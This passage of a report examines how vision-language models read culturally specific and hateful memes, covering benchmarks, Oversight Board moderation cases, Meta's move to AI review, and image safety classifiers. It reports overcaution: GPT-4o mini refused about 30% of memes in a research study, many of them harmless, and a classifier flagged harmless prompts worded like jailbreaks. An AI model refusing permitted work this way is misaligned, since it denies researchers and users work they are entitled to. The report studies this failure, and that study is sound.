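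A model that received the note without the meme would show how much the note gives away. *MemeCULT-1K* has no such test.

The notes also did not fix many errors that seemed to come from missing knowledge. For the open model Gemma-3-12B, such errors made up 63% of failures on Bengali memes, and the notes fixed only 22% of them. Either the notes left out the relevant facts, or the model could not connect those facts to the picture. Visual errors were rare, at about 2% or less for the two models examined.

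### Knowledge or language?

The English memes in *MemeCULT-1K* are also South Asian, which helps to separate the effects of culture and language. Models did clearly better on them than on the Bengali memes, even though annotators judged that 41% of the English memes require cultural knowledge, compared with 31% of the Bengali ones. Models therefore probably have trouble reading Bengali as well, and the notes, which are in English, may help partly by giving models information they could not read in the memes.

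The difference occurs mainly in weaker models. Without notes, GPT-5 Nano was rated 3.04 on English memes and 1.98 on Bengali ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better in Bengali (3.84) than in English (3.70). On 54 extra memes in regional Bengali dialects, Gemini 2.5 Pro's similarity score was slightly higher than on standard Bengali, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's fell from 51.8 to 42.4.

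The language of the question can also matter. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) summarises results from CVQA, a set of about 10,000 questions on images from 30 countries. Models did worse when asked in the local language than in English, even about local subjects. For memes, the effects of language and subject are hard to separate by comparing languages alone, because collections in different languages usually differ in subject too. The gap between Chinese and English in *MemeBench* has this problem.

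### Hateful memes in six languages

Even if models understand English best, translating memes into English before checking them may make moderation less accurate. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) took existing collections of hateful and harmless memes in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish, and used Google Translate to put each caption into the other languages. All seven general-purpose models did best with the original captions.

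One Arabic caption, roughly "You made me hate girls", shows how translation can mislead. Arabic speakers would take it as a harmless, exaggerated complaint to a partner, but the English version combines the word "hate" with a protected group, and the model flagged it.

However, the researchers translated only the caption and left the words in the picture untranslated. The model therefore received the same text in two languages, which might confuse it even if the translation were perfect. Native speakers gave the German-to-English translations full marks for preserving meaning, so lost meaning can't easily explain a drop in performance on those. A platform that also translated the words in the picture might get different results.

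Wang and colleagues also varied the language of the instructions and tried adding two examples, one hateful and one harmless, that native speakers had chosen as typical of the local meme culture. The table shows macro-F1 for six of the models, averaged over the six languages.

| | English prompt | Native prompt | English prompt, with examples | Native prompt, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
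| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.3 | 67.1 | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.1 | 55.3 | 65.7 | 65.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.4 | 54.9 | 65.2 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.2 | 49.2 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| CogVLM2 (Chinese) | 48.2 | 28.7 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| InstructBLIP | 31.4 | 38.6 | 58.3 | 59.3 |

The study claims that prompts in the native language significantly improve detection, but when the prompts included no examples, using the native language lowered the average for five of the seven models. Most of GPT-4o-mini's drop came from Arabic, where the share of harmless memes it flagged rose from 22% with an English prompt to 57% with an Arabic one. The researchers think the Arabic prompt made the model react to individual sensitive words, much as models did with counterspeech in FBHM.

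The examples chosen by native speakers are a better-supported remedy. They raised every model's average score when used with native prompts. They reduced GPT-4o-mini's false alarms in Arabic from 57% to 10%, but the share of hateful memes it missed rose from 7% to 36%.

The study did not test examples from another culture or examples picked at random, so it is unclear whether the examples helped because they were local. Any pair of labelled memes might have helped by showing the models what kind of content the labels covered, since each collection has its own definition of hate.

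Two of the six collections also may not contain native memes. The English one is credited to Facebook's dataset, which uses stock photographs, and the German one to a collection of memes translated from English. The German results are especially fragile because, for the four strongest models, the reported error rates and scores are consistent with a test of just 19 memes. These 19 account for about three quarters of Llama 4's average gain from being shown examples when the prompts are in English. All of the models are now old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to the language of the prompt.

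### The same memes in five countries

If informed people disagree about whether a meme is hateful, better knowledge and translation would not settle the question. Bui, Von Der Wense and Lauscher (2025) measured this disagreement in *Multi3Hate* using 300 memes, each in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. People from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China judged the versions in their own language.

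On average, the labels from two countries matched on 74% of the memes. Randomly mixed groups of annotators agreed more often, so individual differences of opinion can't explain all of the disagreement between countries. Labels from the United States and India matched least often, on 67% of the memes, and differed on about 100 of the 300.

Bui and colleagues then tested five VLMs without giving them examples. The models matched the American labels best, even when the meme and the prompt were in another country's main language, such as Hindi for India.

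This result fits the idea that models have absorbed American norms, but the memes originally came from English-language sources. Americans were therefore more likely to know the references, so some of the disagreement may come from annotators who missed the point of a meme rather than from different views about hate. The models may also have learned how Americans react to these particular memes. Having the same five groups judge memes from India or China would help separate these explanations.

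The choice of labels can greatly change a model's score. If a model's answers were 100% accurate against the American labels, the same answers would be 67% accurate against the Indian labels. That 67% would not measure how well the model had understood the memes.

### Who decides the correct label?

People who know a meme's references seem to disagree more about whether it is offensive than about what it means. In *MemeBench*, informed viewers almost always interpreted a meme the same way, so it makes sense to ask a meme's intended audience whether an explanation of it is right. But judging whether the meme is hateful requires deciding whose judgment counts.

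One option is to use the majority's label. Suppose each of the five countries in *Multi3Hate* has one vote on whether a meme is hateful. If pairs of countries agree on 74% of memes on average, then all five agree on somewhere between 35% and 57% of them, and the majority label would match a typical country's own label for 83% to 87%. The mismatches may not be spread evenly across countries, however, and a country with unusual norms would often be outvoted. The majority label also depends on which countries vote. Adding five more European countries could change many labels even if the original five voted the same way.

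Another option is to keep a separate label for each community. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call labelling descriptive when it records people's differing beliefs. Researchers can use descriptive labels to check whose views a model's answers match, but these labels are harder to use for a single decision about a post that people in both India and the United States will see. A country is also a crude proxy for a community, because its majority can outvote the group that a meme attacks.

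The third option is a written policy, which annotators apply regardless of their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues call this prescriptive, and *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends it for content moderation, with rules that take account of a region's laws on hate speech. With a policy, evaluators can identify when a model has misapplied a rule, and they can give the model the rules before it answers. Giving Gemini-3 such rules might have raised its low recall on the Weibo memes that Xing and colleagues collected.

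But a policy only moves the disagreement to the people who write it, and some disagreement over individual cases remains. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) points out that experts can differ even when they apply criminal law. It also mentions another way to handle borderline cases, which is to score each message by how many annotators would call it hate.

These labels measure different things, so a model can be right by one and wrong by another. A meme may offend most people in India but not most Americans, and break no rule of the platform where it appears. A model that could predict all three judgments would understand the meme's reception better than one that had learned only the majority's judgment. Researchers could test this with the *Multi3Hate* memes by asking the model how people in a named country would judge each one, and counting how often it correctly changed its answer between countries.

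## What happens when platforms moderate images with these models?

A platform has to apply its written policy to every image that might break it. Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of posts and other items each quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), so people can check only a tiny share and software has to handle the rest. Moderation happens in stages, and a later stage can correct an earlier misreading or spread it.

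### From upload to appeal

Matching catches copies of images that the platform has already judged. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling on a single Facebook post, describes how Meta does this. Human reviewers choose an image for a bank, and software converts it into a hash, a string of data that works like a fingerprint. When a post contains an image with a matching hash, the software may delete the post, add a warning screen, or ignore the image because reviewers have already approved it, depending on what Meta has set for that bank. The software can check images as people upload them or search existing posts.

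Matching involves no interpretation, so it repeats whatever judgment put the image in the bank. The civil-liberties group CDT (2022) told the Board that Meta also takes part in a database of hashes that companies share to fight terrorism. Outsiders could not tell whether Meta's own banks included those hashes. If they did, one company's mistake could lead to removals on another company's platform.

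If an image matches nothing in a bank, the platform has to use an image safety classifier, which typically estimates the probability that the image breaks a rule. The platform can then remove images with a very high probability, leave up those with a low probability and send the rest for review.

Language models now do part of the review work that people used to do. In 2025, Meta was using them to remove posts from the review queue when it was "highly confident" that the posts broke no rules, according to Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025). This gives human reviewers more time for doubtful posts, but they may never see a dog whistle that the model misclassifies as harmless.

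Users can appeal. At Meta, people usually handle appeals, according to Xiao Yu (2026) in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求*, which recounts reporting by the *Financial Times*.

Sometimes every stage of moderation fails. The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) includes the case of an AI-generated nude image of an Indian public figure on Instagram. A user reported it as pornography, but Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours because nobody had reviewed it, then automatically closed the user's appeal too. Meta removed the image only after the Board took the case, and then added it to a bank so that software would find other copies.

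### A cartoon in the wrong bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police. It shows three uniformed figures beating and kicking someone bleeding on the ground. The text names the police force and includes the words "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta's staff translated as "Baton and Kick". The cartoon accused the police of brutality and broke none of Meta's rules.

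Even so, someone put it in a bank of images linked to criminal organisations. It is unclear why, but a reviewer who noticed only an emblem, uniforms and a beating might have taken it for a violent gang's badge. Meta told the Oversight Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters this kind of bank, so if the reviewers followed the procedure, two people made the same mistake.

The software removed the user's post in January 2022, 16 months after it went up. Only three people had viewed it, and nobody had reported it. The user appealed and lost, but Meta changed its reason for the removal, saying that the cartoon broke its rule against inciting violence.

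Most other appeals against the cartoon's removal succeeded, with reviewers restoring the image in 210 of 215 cases (98%). Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank, where it could trigger further removals.

A few successful appeals should have been enough to raise suspicion that the image didn't break the rules, because they all concerned that same image. If reviewers wrongly approved one rule-breaking image in ten, and each judged independently, the chance of five wrong approvals in a row would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

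Meta had software to detect this pattern, and it alerted an engineering team around the time the user's post was removed. A month later, when the Board raised the case, the cartoon was still in the bank. A person had therefore misread the cartoon originally, automated systems had repeatedly removed it, and Meta's staff and procedures had failed to stop the removals.

The 98% figure applies to one image and doesn't measure the banks' overall accuracy. It is also unclear how many people lost a post without appealing. Meta verified the total number of removals but barred the Board from publishing it, arguing that the number would give a misleading picture of the banks' quality.

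The Board recommended that Meta reassess banked images after many successful appeals, set a time limit for removing mistakes, and publish error rates for each policy. Meta responded in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find false positives.

If a platform let a VLM choose images for its banks, the model's misreadings would spread in the same way. A VLM could also check each match before the software deletes anything, which would be slower but might catch a mistaken entry the first time someone posted the image.

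### Two buttons and a film poster

In the "two buttons" meme, a sweating cartoon character has to choose between two red buttons. People usually label the buttons with two conflicting things that someone wants to have or believe at once. In December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version with a Turkish flag in place of the character's face. The buttons read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it".

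To understand the meme, a viewer has to know that the flag stands for the Turkish government and that the template mocks whoever is sweating. They also have to notice that the two statements conflict, since nobody can have deserved something that never happened. Someone who reads only the words will see a denial of genocide and an attack on Armenians.

According to the Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme*, two human moderators reviewed the post and both decided it should come down, one under the rule against hate speech and the other under the rule against cruelty to victims. Facebook removed the post and upheld the removal on appeal. It argued that the sweating character could be either condemning or embracing the statements.

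Most of the Board disagreed. They pointed to the flag, the template's usual purpose, and the meme's accompanying "thinking face" emoji, which people often use sarcastically. They concluded that the user was attributing the statements to the Turkish government to condemn them. A minority found the user's intention unclear and would have left the post down. The Board split even with commissioned research and 23 public comments to draw on, so a moderator with only a few moments could hardly have been sure.

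A person made the original mistake, if it was one, and Facebook's rules made it more likely. The company had an exception for satire but left it out of its public standards. After the ruling, it promised to add the exception, according to Engadget's *Facebook will add 'satire exception' to its community standards*.

A similar problem arose with an invented conversation on X in which someone praises Hitler and the Ku Klux Klan and Elon Musk replies that he is looking into it. The user who shared it on Instagram wanted to criticise Musk for engaging with extremists. Meta removed the post but restored it after the Oversight Board raised the case, according to the Board's *Elon Musk Satire*. Meta's rules allow such content if the author is mocking it or attributes it to someone in order to mock them. A moderator therefore has to identify the target of the mockery, which was also difficult for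 models in several tests of memes and satire.

In the last case, from the 2024 US election, a Facebook user posted an altered poster for the film *Dumb and Dumber*, with the faces of Kamala Harris and her running mate, Tim Walz, on the two actors. As on the original poster, the figures are pinching each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta removed the post under a ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings".

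The Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* calls the post "commonplace" satire and criticises Meta for failing to recognise it. But Meta restored the post because the company doesn't count the kind of pinching shown as sexual activity. Meta's *Depiction of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) confirms the error without mentioning satire. So a moderator could have understood the joke and still misapplied the rule.

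The same ban covered the nude image of the Indian public figure that Meta had left up, so neither a stricter nor a looser rule would have solved both problems.

| | Original mistake | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Police cartoon | Human | Software removed copies, and staff left it in the bank |
| Two buttons | Human | Facebook upheld the removal on appeal |
| Musk conversation | Unclear | Meta restored it after the Board raised the case |
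| Harris and Walz | Unclear | Meta restored it after the Board raised the case |
| Nude AI image | Automated closure of a report | The system also closed the appeal |

No VLM is known to have misread the image in any of these cases. Replacing people with models could therefore reduce such errors, if the models recognise satire better than hurried moderators do.

### A thousand violations in a million images

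Precision falls when violations are rare, and on a large platform the effect can be severe. Suppose that 1,000 out of 1,000,000 images break the rules. A classifier has 90% recall, so it flags 900 of them and misses 100. It also has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless images, or 9,990. Its precision is

900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

If the platform removed every flagged image, about 11 out of 12 removals would be wrong. The table shows how much this depends on the false-positive rate.

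| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

A violation rate of one in a thousand is realistic. In late 2025, Meta estimated the prevalence of violent and graphic content at 0.15% to 0.16% on Facebook, and of adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.09% to 0.11% on Instagram.

Meta's precision is much higher than 8%. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, according to Social Media Today. Either its classifiers raise far fewer false alarms than the example's, or later stages catch most of them. The overall average may also include many easy cases, such as spam, and is weak evidence of accuracy on memes.

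Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in that quarter. This percentage is much smaller than the error rate for Facebook removals, which was up to one in ten, because Meta removed less than 1% of all content. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that the company counted over 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that such counts include mistakes by both software and human reviewers, so they can't be used to tell which is more accurate.

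### Meta hands review to language models

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. It said it would introduce the systems over several years, and only where they consistently did better than its existing methods. People would continue to make the most serious decisions, such as those about reports to the police and appeals against disabled accounts.

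Meta (2026) reported that in early tests, the systems caught 5,000 attempted scams a day that no review team had found, and cut user reports about impersonation of the most affected celebrities by over 80%. They also found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. One system identified a fake sports shop from a genuine logo, very low prices and a suspicious web address, so at least some of the systems can combine evidence from pictures and text.

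None of these results concerns hateful memes, satire or dog whistles. Scammers and impersonators want people to take their posts literally, whereas satirists don't, so success with scams and impersonation is weak evidence of success with satire. Meta says the systems can adapt to "cultural nuance", code words and new emoji meanings, but its announcement includes no test of this.

Meta says the systems also work in the languages spoken by 98% of people online, and that its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. The figure only describes coverage, so the systems could be much less accurate in some of those languages than in others. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues replied to the announcement in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, but they changed the figure to 98% of the languages spoken online. That would be a far stronger claim, because a small number of languages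 accounts for most internet users.

In June, the *Financial Times* reported that language models had already replaced people for about half of the requests for human review at Meta. The company aimed to raise this share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's summary of the report, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, adds that Meta had been using Google's Gemini but was switching to its own model, Muse Spark.

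The models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, according to the same account. They can therefore learn the reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers have often removed memes like the one about the Armenian genocide, a model trained on their decisions will tend to do the same, even if it could explain the joke when asked.

### Errors in the election season

In the autumn of 2026, Meta had to explain several errors that affected political campaigns. Wallace (2026) describes cases from Brazil and the United States in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*.

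President Lula's campaign complained to Brazil's electoral court that Meta had restricted his posts. It also complained that automatic translation had turned a comment calling his opponent a future prisoner ("presidiário") into one calling him a future president. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring either candidate. On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally. Meta replied with a list of 17 measures, including a promise that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

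Two days after the order, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. The company first blamed an unusually high rate of activity. The next day, it said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. A candidate for the US Senate in Florida also faced restrictions, which Meta again blamed on errors in its systems.

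These cases involve accounts, reach and translation, so they are evidence that automation can fail at a bad moment, but not that a model misunderstood a picture.

Later in November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the new systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts they should leave up. Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees also find it harder to get a mistake corrected, because some of the teams they would have contacted no longer exist. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more of the posts that break the rules.

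Outside counts of takedowns are inconclusive. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns by Meta in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Some of the increase could be because more people knew about the group and reported takedowns to it. The count also covers whole accounts, which Meta may suspend for reasons unrelated to what a post means.

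### How both accounts could be true

Meta's figures are averages, so the models could do better than human reviewers overall and still do worse outside English. For example, if human reviewers made 900 mistakes on English posts and 100 on all others in a test, and the models made 720 and 150, the models would have cut total mistakes from 1,000 to 870 but made 50% more outside English.

| Mistakes | Human reviewers | Models | Change |
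|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 720 | −20% |
| Other languages | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

These numbers are invented, but they fit both the average Meta announced and the employees' complaint. The same thing could happen with types of content. A large improvement on scams could hide a decline on satire, which is much rarer.

To judge the change, outsiders would need the rates of wrongful removals and missed violations for each language and type of content, with memes, cartoons and photographs listed separately. The models and the human reviewers should judge the same posts, and Meta should say how much time the reviewers had. It would also help to know who supplied the correct answers. Meta says that when it measures precision, two people may label an item, and a third decides if they disagree. For satire, the share of items that needed a third person would be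 almost as informative as the score.

The test sets would have to be large. Suppose that people misjudge 10% of posts in some language and models misjudge 8.7%, which is 13% fewer. If the two groups judged different posts, detecting this difference reliably would take about 8,000 posts per group. A test on a few hundred Bengali posts could detect only very poor performance by the models.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* already gives some figures for each policy, including the prevalence of hateful conduct, the amount of content Meta acted on, and the numbers of appeals and restored posts. These figures are hard to compare over time if the people or models doing the measuring change. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose by about half, which Meta attributed to new training for the reviewers who label the samples. The company now plans to use AI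 to measure prevalence as well. If the measuring model missed the same coded symbols as the enforcing model, the published figures would understate the prevalence of violating content.

### Regional reviewers, escalation, context and appeals

Employing reviewers who know the region is the most direct remedy for missing cultural knowledge. A Colombian would probably have recognised the police crest. After the two-buttons case, the Board recommended giving moderators access to Facebook's local teams and enough time to consult them. Meta reported doing this, but the Board wrote in its ruling on the Musk satire that it could not verify the claim. Local knowledge also doesn't guarantee correct decisions, since human reviewers left up the posts that used emojis to compare Black people to monkeys. When communities disagree about what is hateful, the platform still has to decide whose label to use.

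Having local experts review every image would be too expensive, so a platform might send them only the uncertain cases. In the example with a million images, the classifier flags 10,890, which one person could review in about 180 hours at a minute each. If the reviewers confirm 95% of the real violations and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless images, the platform would remove 855 images correctly and about 500 wrongly, raising precision from 8% to 63%.

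This calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. If the second reviewer is another model trained on the same past decisions, it may misjudge the same memes, and the improvement could be much smaller. A person and a model probably share fewer mistakes than two similar models do.

Escalation also depends on the first model having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. If it confidently classifies counterspeech as hate, or a dog whistle as an ordinary phrase, it will not escalate the image. Checking a random sample of approved images would reveal missed violations, but slowly. In the example, the classifier approves 989,110 images, of which 100 break the rules, so a reviewer would have to check nearly 10,000 on average to find one. Concentrating on groups where coded language is common would be more efficient.

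Showing the model the surrounding post is easy and would sometimes be essential. The majority of the Board thought the emoji posted with the two-buttons meme helped show the user's intention. But in tests by Xing and colleagues, adding the post helped one model detect hate and made several others slightly worse at it, so a platform should test this on its own posts first. Matching software has a different problem. Its bank stores only the image, so it treats a copy posted to condemn the image the same as one posted in approval.

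Appeals can let users explain what they meant by a post. The Board recommended letting users say that their post was satire, or that they shared hateful material to condemn it, and giving such appeals priority for human review. Meta committed to the first recommendation, according to its *Adding Context to User Appeals*. People who post dog whistles can also claim to be joking, so a reviewer can't simply accept the explanation.

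An appeal can correct a wrongful removal only if the user files one, and the correction may come too late. The Colombian user got the cartoon back after about a month, and even a 90-minute delay mattered to the organisers of a one-day protest. Appeals by authors don't help with hateful posts that stay up, because those authors have no reason to complain. For those posts, the platform has to rely on reports from other users.

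Of these remedies, using appeals to correct the banks has the clearest case. In Colombia, the platform had already paid for human reviews that produced 210 correct answers. It only had to apply them to every copy of the image instead of one post at a time.

### The Oversight Board's study of language models

On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board announced that it would write guidance for all companies that use language models to moderate content. Aswad and the other co-chairs had responded to Meta's plans in March. They expected benefits including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and less exposure of human reviewers to disturbing material. But they warned that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language", and urged Meta to publish test results from different cultures and conflict zones.

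The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invites public comment on how LLMs compare with older classifiers and human reviewers. It also asks when a case should go to a person, how models can use context without inventing facts, and how outsiders could audit them. Its topics include content with images, audio or video, and languages with little training data.

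In October, CyberWell (2026), which monitors antisemitism online, submitted a comment in which it stressed that posts need to be interpreted in context. As of early December, the Board does not appear to have published its report or any preliminary findings.

Meta has given the Board early, confidential access to the new system, so the Board may be able to answer questions that outside researchers can't. But unless Meta agrees to release error rates by language and type of content, the Board could be left as it was in the cartoon case, when it knew how many posts the software had removed but could not disclose the number.

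## Can these models be trusted to check images and label data?

Outside content moderation, AI developers use VLMs in place of people to screen images in the inputs and outputs of other AI systems, and researchers use them to label image datasets or grade other models' answers about images. Misreadings can be harder to correct in this work because nobody appeals a wrong label in a dataset, as a user can when a platform removes their post. The error then affects everyone who later trains or tests a model on that dataset.

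### How a classifier applies a written policy

According to *OmniGuard* (2025), an image safety classifier typically receives a written policy and the content, labels the content safe or unsafe, lists any categories of rule the content breaks, and writes a short justification.

The right answer depends on the policy as well as the image. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a couple embracing. Most people would call the picture safe, but one of the study's five policies bans any image of physical intimacy, so a classifier applying that policy should block it. The strictest policy bans 59% of the study's test images, and the most permissive bans none.

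Some classifiers let developers change the rules more than others. According to Piao and colleagues, Meta's Llama Guard has 14 categories, which developers can switch off but can't restructure without retraining the model. LlavaGuard lets them adjust the rules within its nine categories but not add categories. Google's ShieldGemma lets them reword the prompt and choose how confident the model must be before it blocks an image. *SafeVision* goes further by accepting new categories in the prompt.

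### The same image under different rules

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether classifiers follow the policy they are given. The test has 2,000 cases but only 265 images, because each image appears under several policies. For example, a policy for medical education permits nudity in a medical context, while a strict family policy bans all nudity. Almost every image is acceptable under some policies but not others, so a model can't succeed by learning which images look risky.

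The table shows accuracy and the Policy Shift Score, which gives a model credit only for correctly handling policy changes for the same image. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8% | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1 |
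| People | 89.0% | – |

ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard 4, which *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes as a classifier for text and for text combined with images, did little better than guessing. Neither model was designed to follow arbitrary policies, and their scores show that a developer can't simply paste a new policy into the prompt and expect them to apply it. The scores don't measure how well the models apply their own categories.

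PolicyShiftGuard, the researchers' own model, learned from pairs of cases in which one policy blocks an image and another permits it. If s is the model's score for the answer "unsafe", the training penalty for a pair is

max(0, m − (s under the blocking policy − s under the permitting policy))

A model that ignores the policy gives both cases the same score and receives the full penalty, m. The penalty is zero when the score under the blocking policy is at least m higher than the other. The trained model was 86.3% accurate on the kinds of policy it had trained on, but only 69.9% on new kinds.

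Reasoning before answering also raised the accuracy of the open model Qwen3.5-35B from 60.2% to 67.2%. But it increased the time per image from about 0.1 seconds to 13 seconds, which is a long delay for a system that has to screen every image.

Models also helped make this test. Three VLMs recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting, and a program applied each policy's rule to the majority answers to produce the labels. The VLMs agreed on 97.5% of these facts, but the program could not catch an error they all made. People who judged a sample without seeing the labels agreed with 88% to 90% of the labels, so either the person or the label was wrong in about one case in ten.

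The test's categories include nudity, violence, regulated goods and cultural taboos, which mostly concern what an image shows and where it appears, not what its author meant. Piao and colleagues also report results from UnsafeBench, an older collection that includes hateful images. Llama Guard scored 0 out of 100 on hateful images and 44.6 on sexual ones, while ShieldGemma 2 scored 24.1 and 72.9. Hate is probably harder to detect because it depends more on interpretation, although differences between the models' definitions and the collection's could explain some of the gap.

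Classifiers can also flag harmless content because of its wording. *Omni-UBench* (2026) combined harmless images with harmless instructions worded like jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules. Gemini-2.5-Flash wrongly flagged 37% of these combinations, and MiMo-V2.5 flagged 15%.

### When GPT-4o mini refused to read a meme

A safety filter that reacts to the picture or the words alone could block a meme before a model interprets the two together. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, looked for such filters in OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They gave the model 500 memes from Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset, with each meme's words also typed out separately, and asked it to consider the picture, the text and their combined meaning before deciding whether the meme was hateful. The model refused to process 144 (30%) of the 487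 memes with usable results.

The researchers then sent each of these 144 images again, replacing the typed text with a neutral request to analyse the image. The model refused 72 of them, so the researchers attributed those refusals to the image. It accepted the other 72, so by elimination they attributed the original refusals to the text. They conclude that GPT-4o mini has separate filters for images and text, which act before the model can combine the two.

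The blocked images included harmless pictures of a laughing Leonardo DiCaprio, the television adventurer Bear Grylls, a Pride parade and a group of Ethiopian Jews. One of the memes blocked for its text, which the dataset labels as not hateful, read "indians evolution after 15august1947", a reference to the date of India's independence.

The study doesn't report how many of the 144 blocked memes were harmless, but its figures imply at least 31. The results table supposedly leaves out refusals, yet its entries add up to all 487 memes, and according to an appendix, refusals count as "hateful" answers. Only 113 of the 217 memes in the "hateful" column were hateful, so at least 31 of the 144 refusals must have been for harmless memes. Subtracting the refusals from the 217 also shows that the model called only 73 of the 343 memes it answered hateful. The study describes the model as flagging memes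 aggressively, but that description fits its refusals better than its judgments.

The evidence for two separate filters is weak. The researchers never sent the text alone, so the combination of text and image could have triggered some of the refusals they attributed to text. The images in this dataset also have the meme's words printed on them, and the researchers don't mention removing those words, so a refusal attributed to the image could be a reaction to its words. In the cases attributed to text, the model accepted the image with the same words printed on it, so the typed copy or the instruction to look for hate may have triggered the refusal.

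All the examples of blocked images show people, and *PUMA* found that GPT models often refuse to identify people. Some of the images may therefore have been blocked for privacy rather than hate. Outsiders also can't tell whether a refusal comes from a separate filter or from the model's own training.

Refusals are a practical problem for research, whatever their cause. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) left OpenAI's reasoning models out of the comparison of hateful-meme detectors in *ExPO-HM* because the company's server blocked over 30% of their requests. Someone labelling a dataset with such a model would have to either leave out the blocked memes, which are not a random sample, or count them as hateful. The second option would mislabel harmless memes, such as the one that mentions the date of India's independence.

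### Labelling a test and then taking it

When a model helps to label a dataset and is then tested on it, its score partly measures agreement with its own labels. Suppose two models each judge 900 of 1,000 memes correctly but make different mistakes. One of them supplied the original labels, and human checkers corrected all but 30 of its 100 errors. The test counts those 30 errors as correct, so that model scores 93%. The other model judged the same 30 memes correctly but is marked wrong on them, so it scores 87% despite being equally accurate.

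This may have happened with M³, the dataset of memes and posts from 4chan, X and Weibo. Xing and colleagues had 535,471 candidate memes, too many for people to label, so they had three VLMs label them first: GLM-4v-flash, a version of LLaVA-v1.6, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the models largely agreed, the system accepted their label, and people reviewed the rest. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was later tested on memes without their posts, its accuracy of 90.3% was the highest of any model.

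Human checks reduced the risk of circularity. Three graduates voted on the 3,179 memes left after the first stage and cut the collection to 2,455. In an audit of 200 labels on which the models had agreed, at least two of the graduates accepted 197. But the graduates could not change a label, only accept or reject it. If all three models had wrongly labelled a hateful meme "normal", the graduates could only remove it, so the final test probably contains too few of the memes that mislead models.

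It is unclear how much circularity contributed to Qwen's lead. Its accuracy fell to 86.5% when it was given the posts, although this was still the highest by half a point. If Qwen were repeating its earlier answers, it should have done better with the posts, because the models had them when they first labelled memes as hateful or normal. GPT-4o didn't seem to benefit from helping to make the dataset either. It drafted the explanations of why memes were hateful, which people then edited, but Gemini-3's explanations matched the final versions more closely.

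To test this directly, people could label a few hundred of the original candidates without seeing any model's answer, to check whether Qwen still came first. Another safeguard is to repeat the evaluation with a model that had no part in the labelling. *ShieldCLIP* (2026), a study of how to make image generators produce less harmful content, did this with LlavaGuard because two other classifiers had labelled its data, and found similar results. This is good evidence as long as LlavaGuard doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the other two.

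### Judges that are also contestants

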